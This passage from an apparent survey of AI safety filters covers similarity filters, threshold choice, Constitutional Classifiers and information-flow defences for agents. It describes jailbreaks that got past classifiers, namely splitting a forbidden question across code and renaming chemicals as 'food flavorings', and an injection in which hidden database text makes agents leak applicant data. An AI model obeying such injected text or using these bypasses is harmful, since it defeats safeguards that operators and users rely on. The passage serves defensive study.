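of the embedding's length. For a picture with the highest possible score of 1 and a cut-off of 0.5, this is 1/101, or about 1%, which turns the embedding by at most 0.6 degrees. The guarantee is sound, but it gives little protection against someone who can rewrite the prompt. In one attack that searches for new wordings, Espresso missed 40% of nude pictures and 70% of disturbing ones.

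### Comparing with sets and retraining the space

Another repair compares an input with several harmful and several benign examples, so that one badly placed example matters less. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) retrieves the examples of each kind nearest to a prompt and combines the similarities for each kind into one number. A small neural network turns the two numbers into a verdict. If the verdict is "unsafe", the system blurs the part of the picture that matches the harmful examples instead of refusing the request, which gives an attacker less information about where the boundary lies.

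The system removed 97% to 99.7% of the exposed body parts that an automatic detector found in unfiltered pictures, compared with 71% to 75% for Stable Diffusion's own safety checker. These figures measure the retrieval and the blurring together, so they don't show how much the comparison with sets contributed. An attacker has to imitate only the nearest benign examples, because Zhang and colleagues' rule uses no others. This weakens their argument that an adversarial prompt cannot easily resemble a whole distribution of benign prompts. In Galinkin and Sablotny's test, using ten neighbours also worked slightly worse than using one.

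Zhang and colleagues also retrain the space, by adding a small network on top of CLIP that moves harmful and benign prompts apart. How much retraining helps depends on the concept. When Das and colleagues retrained Espresso, the margin by which adversarial pictures stayed closer to the forbidden phrase grew by 64% for nudity but by less than 2% for Taylor Swift.

Retraining can also make the policy harder to change. Zheng and colleagues note that developers who use their retrained system can't define additional topics. Retraining doesn't remove the overlap between harmful and benign prompts either. *Reflex-Guard* found that a benign framing moves a harmful prompt into the region between the harmful and benign clusters, where any threshold misclassifies some prompts.

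### Choosing a threshold

The right threshold depends on how rare forbidden requests are. Suppose one request in 10,000 is forbidden, and a filter catches 80% of forbidden requests and flags 1% of permitted ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are forbidden and the filter catches 80 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 permitted ones. The share of its alerts that are right is

80 / (80 + 9,999) ≈ 0.8%

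For half of the alerts to be right, the filter would have to catch the same 80 requests while flagging only one permitted request in 12,500, a false-positive rate of 0.008%. If every alert means a refusal, the original filter wrongly refuses about 125 permitted requests for each forbidden one it catches, so it makes sense only if letting one forbidden request through does at least 125 times as much harm as refusing a permitted one.

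A second check increases the share of alerts that are correct. Suppose the first stage catches 95% of forbidden requests and flags 5% of permitted ones, and the second catches 90% of the forbidden requests it receives and flags 1% of the permitted ones. Out of a million requests, the first stage sends about 50,000 to the second, which flags about 86 forbidden and 500 permitted ones, so about 15% of the alerts are correct. This assumes that the two stages make independent mistakes. If alarming vocabulary misleads both, the second stage will remove fewer false alarms.

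AUROC is a poor guide to performance at low false-positive rates. In Llorente-Saguer's tests, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts when it flagged 1% of harmless ones. An operator should decide how many false alarms users will accept, find the threshold that produces that many, and then measure the share of harmful prompts caught.

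The threshold should be chosen on one set of texts and its errors measured on another, preferably one written by different people. Galinkin and Sablotny's random forest had an average F1 of 0.97 in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on four-fifths of the data and tests on the rest. It scored 0.83 on a separate part of the same collection and 0.28 on ToxicChat. F1 falls when jailbreaks are rarer, but the share of jailbreaks missed also rose, from 22% to 81%. Even a threshold chosen on separate data can fail when the format of the texts changes, as Xiao found with the word-overlap guardrail.

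Confirming a low false-positive rate requires a large sample. If a filter flags none of 3,000 randomly chosen permitted requests, the operator can be 95% confident that it flags fewer than about 0.1% of them. Confirming a rate below 0.008% with the same confidence takes about 37,500 requests with none flagged. This is often feasible because ordinary traffic usually contains plenty of permitted requests, although someone has to check that they are permitted.

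Random traffic contains few texts close to the boundary, so the operator also needs a test that separates wording from meaning, like the two-by-two design in Frias's audit. For each stored example, a writer who hasn't seen the filter's scores produces four kinds of text. For "The butler stole the painting", they might be:

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | The butler has stolen the painting | It was the manservant who made off with the canvas |
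| Permitted | The butler dusted the painting | When does the club meet? |

The operator should report errors separately for each cell, because an average can hide a complete failure in one of them. The most informative comparison is between permitted texts with close wording and forbidden texts with distant wording. If the permitted sentence about dusting scores 0.86 and the forbidden one about the manservant scores 0.64, no threshold can block the second and pass the first. The operator then knows before deployment that the filter can only detect near-copies or serve as a first stage.

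### Reading the whole exchange

Some forbidden content can be recognised only from a request and its reply together. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson, 2026) gives an example in which neither message looks harmful by itself: a customer asks about a missing parcel, and an assistant immediately grants a $250 refund.

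Akrout and colleagues fit two rules that predict each token's embedding from the previous one, one on safe text and one on unsafe text, and check which predicts a new text better. On one safety dataset, including the prompt raised F1 from 72.8% to 77.0% for replies of at least 150 tokens, using the best of three encoders. A guard model fine-tuned on the task did better, though the paper gives its score as 80.8% in one place and 86.8% in another. The method models the prompt and reply separately and pools the prediction errors, so it combines evidence from both without checking whether the reply is appropriate to the prompt.

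A language model that processes both together can make that check. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two generations of such classifiers, both aimed mainly at requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a written list of restricted subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A language model writes training examples for each subject, and other language models learn from them to classify requests and replies. Listing permitted subjects reduces needless refusals, much as a permitted phrase does in Espresso.

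In more than 3,000 hours of testing, no participant found a method that got an early version to answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. That version also refused many legitimate requests. A later version refused more than 95% of new jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone. It increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. The results from human testers apply to the early version, not to the one that added few refusals in ordinary use.

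The first generation of Constitutional Classifiers judged requests and replies separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways past them. Attackers scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it, or told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" in its reply. Such tricks also made the model less useful. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

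The proposed remedy is an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply as the model writes it, together with the request. The exchange contains the instruction that gave "food flavorings" its special meaning.

The final system uses a probe on the protected model as its first stage to reduce computation. In one example from the paper, the probe uses about 20,000 times less computation per token than a small separate classifier. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system bases its verdict on a weighted average of the two scores. In tests on known jailbreaks, the probe alone did almost as well as the separate classifier, so an attacker gains less by targeting the first stage than if it were a similarity filter. The mistakes of the probe and the separate classifier also overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

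The table compares four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. An attack counts as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
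| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in compute is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain, because one success in 198,000 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate higher than the first system's. The paper contrasts the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but its own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, although they needed automated tools and much effort.

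Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection. In real traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of requests, so the public data gave the right order of magnitude but not the exact rate. Even these low rates can produce mostly mistaken refusals when misuse is very rare. If one request in 10,000 were forbidden and a system refused 0.05% of requests, at least four out of five refusals would be mistakes, even if the system caught every forbidden request.

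An exchange classifier still has no information from outside the exchange, such as other conversations, privately agreed codes or proof of who is asking.

### Tracking permissions

When a rule depends on who may see or do something, an operator can record the permissions instead of inferring them from text. Recorded permissions are especially useful for AI agents, which read emails and documents and then act through software tools. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that the agent reads (indirect prompt injection). A similarity filter could compare each document with known injections, but it might miss one that is worded differently.

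*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a Microsoft system that doesn't need to recognise the injection. It attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for whether the source is trusted and one for who may read it. Combined data carries the restrictions of all its sources, so if Ann and Ben may read one document and Ben and Cal may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. Before the agent takes an important action, ordinary program code checks the labels against a fixed policy, which might forbid emails to outside addresses whenever the agent has read an untrusted message.

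If applied strictly, such a policy would stop an agent from doing much after reading one untrusted email. To avoid this, Fides can store untrusted text without showing it to the model that plans the agent's actions. A second model with no access to tools can read the text and return an answer in a restricted format.

With suitable policies, Fides stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents. With the policy checks turned off, some attacks succeeded, so the labels alone are not enough. Under the same policies, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. Without policies, Fides's added mechanisms reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%.

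CaMeL, another design from 2025, more strictly separates planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program for the whole task. A second model processes untrusted data but cannot call tools. As the program runs, an interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before each tool call. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminates nearly all of AgentDojo's injection attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks.

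In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues show that this protection can fail when agents give one another instructions. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its message to the agent that sends notifications, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and sent the data to both Julie and the outside address.

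Multi-CaMeL closes the gap between agents by sending trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so the label survives when one agent calls another. In an extended version of AgentDojo, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The gap therefore mattered little for the benchmark's attacks, although a purpose-built attack could exploit it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

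The experiments used no policies on where data may go, so they show only that injected text could not add new actions to the plan. Injected text could still distort a summary the user had asked for. Fides and CaMeL also depend on correct labels and policies, and both treat the user's request as trusted.

Neither system judges what a text means. The book club could label the file that contains the last chapter and stop an agent from sending it to members who haven't finished the book. But if the language model learned the ending from its training data, it can give the ending away without using the labelled file, so the club still needs a filter that can recognise spoilers.
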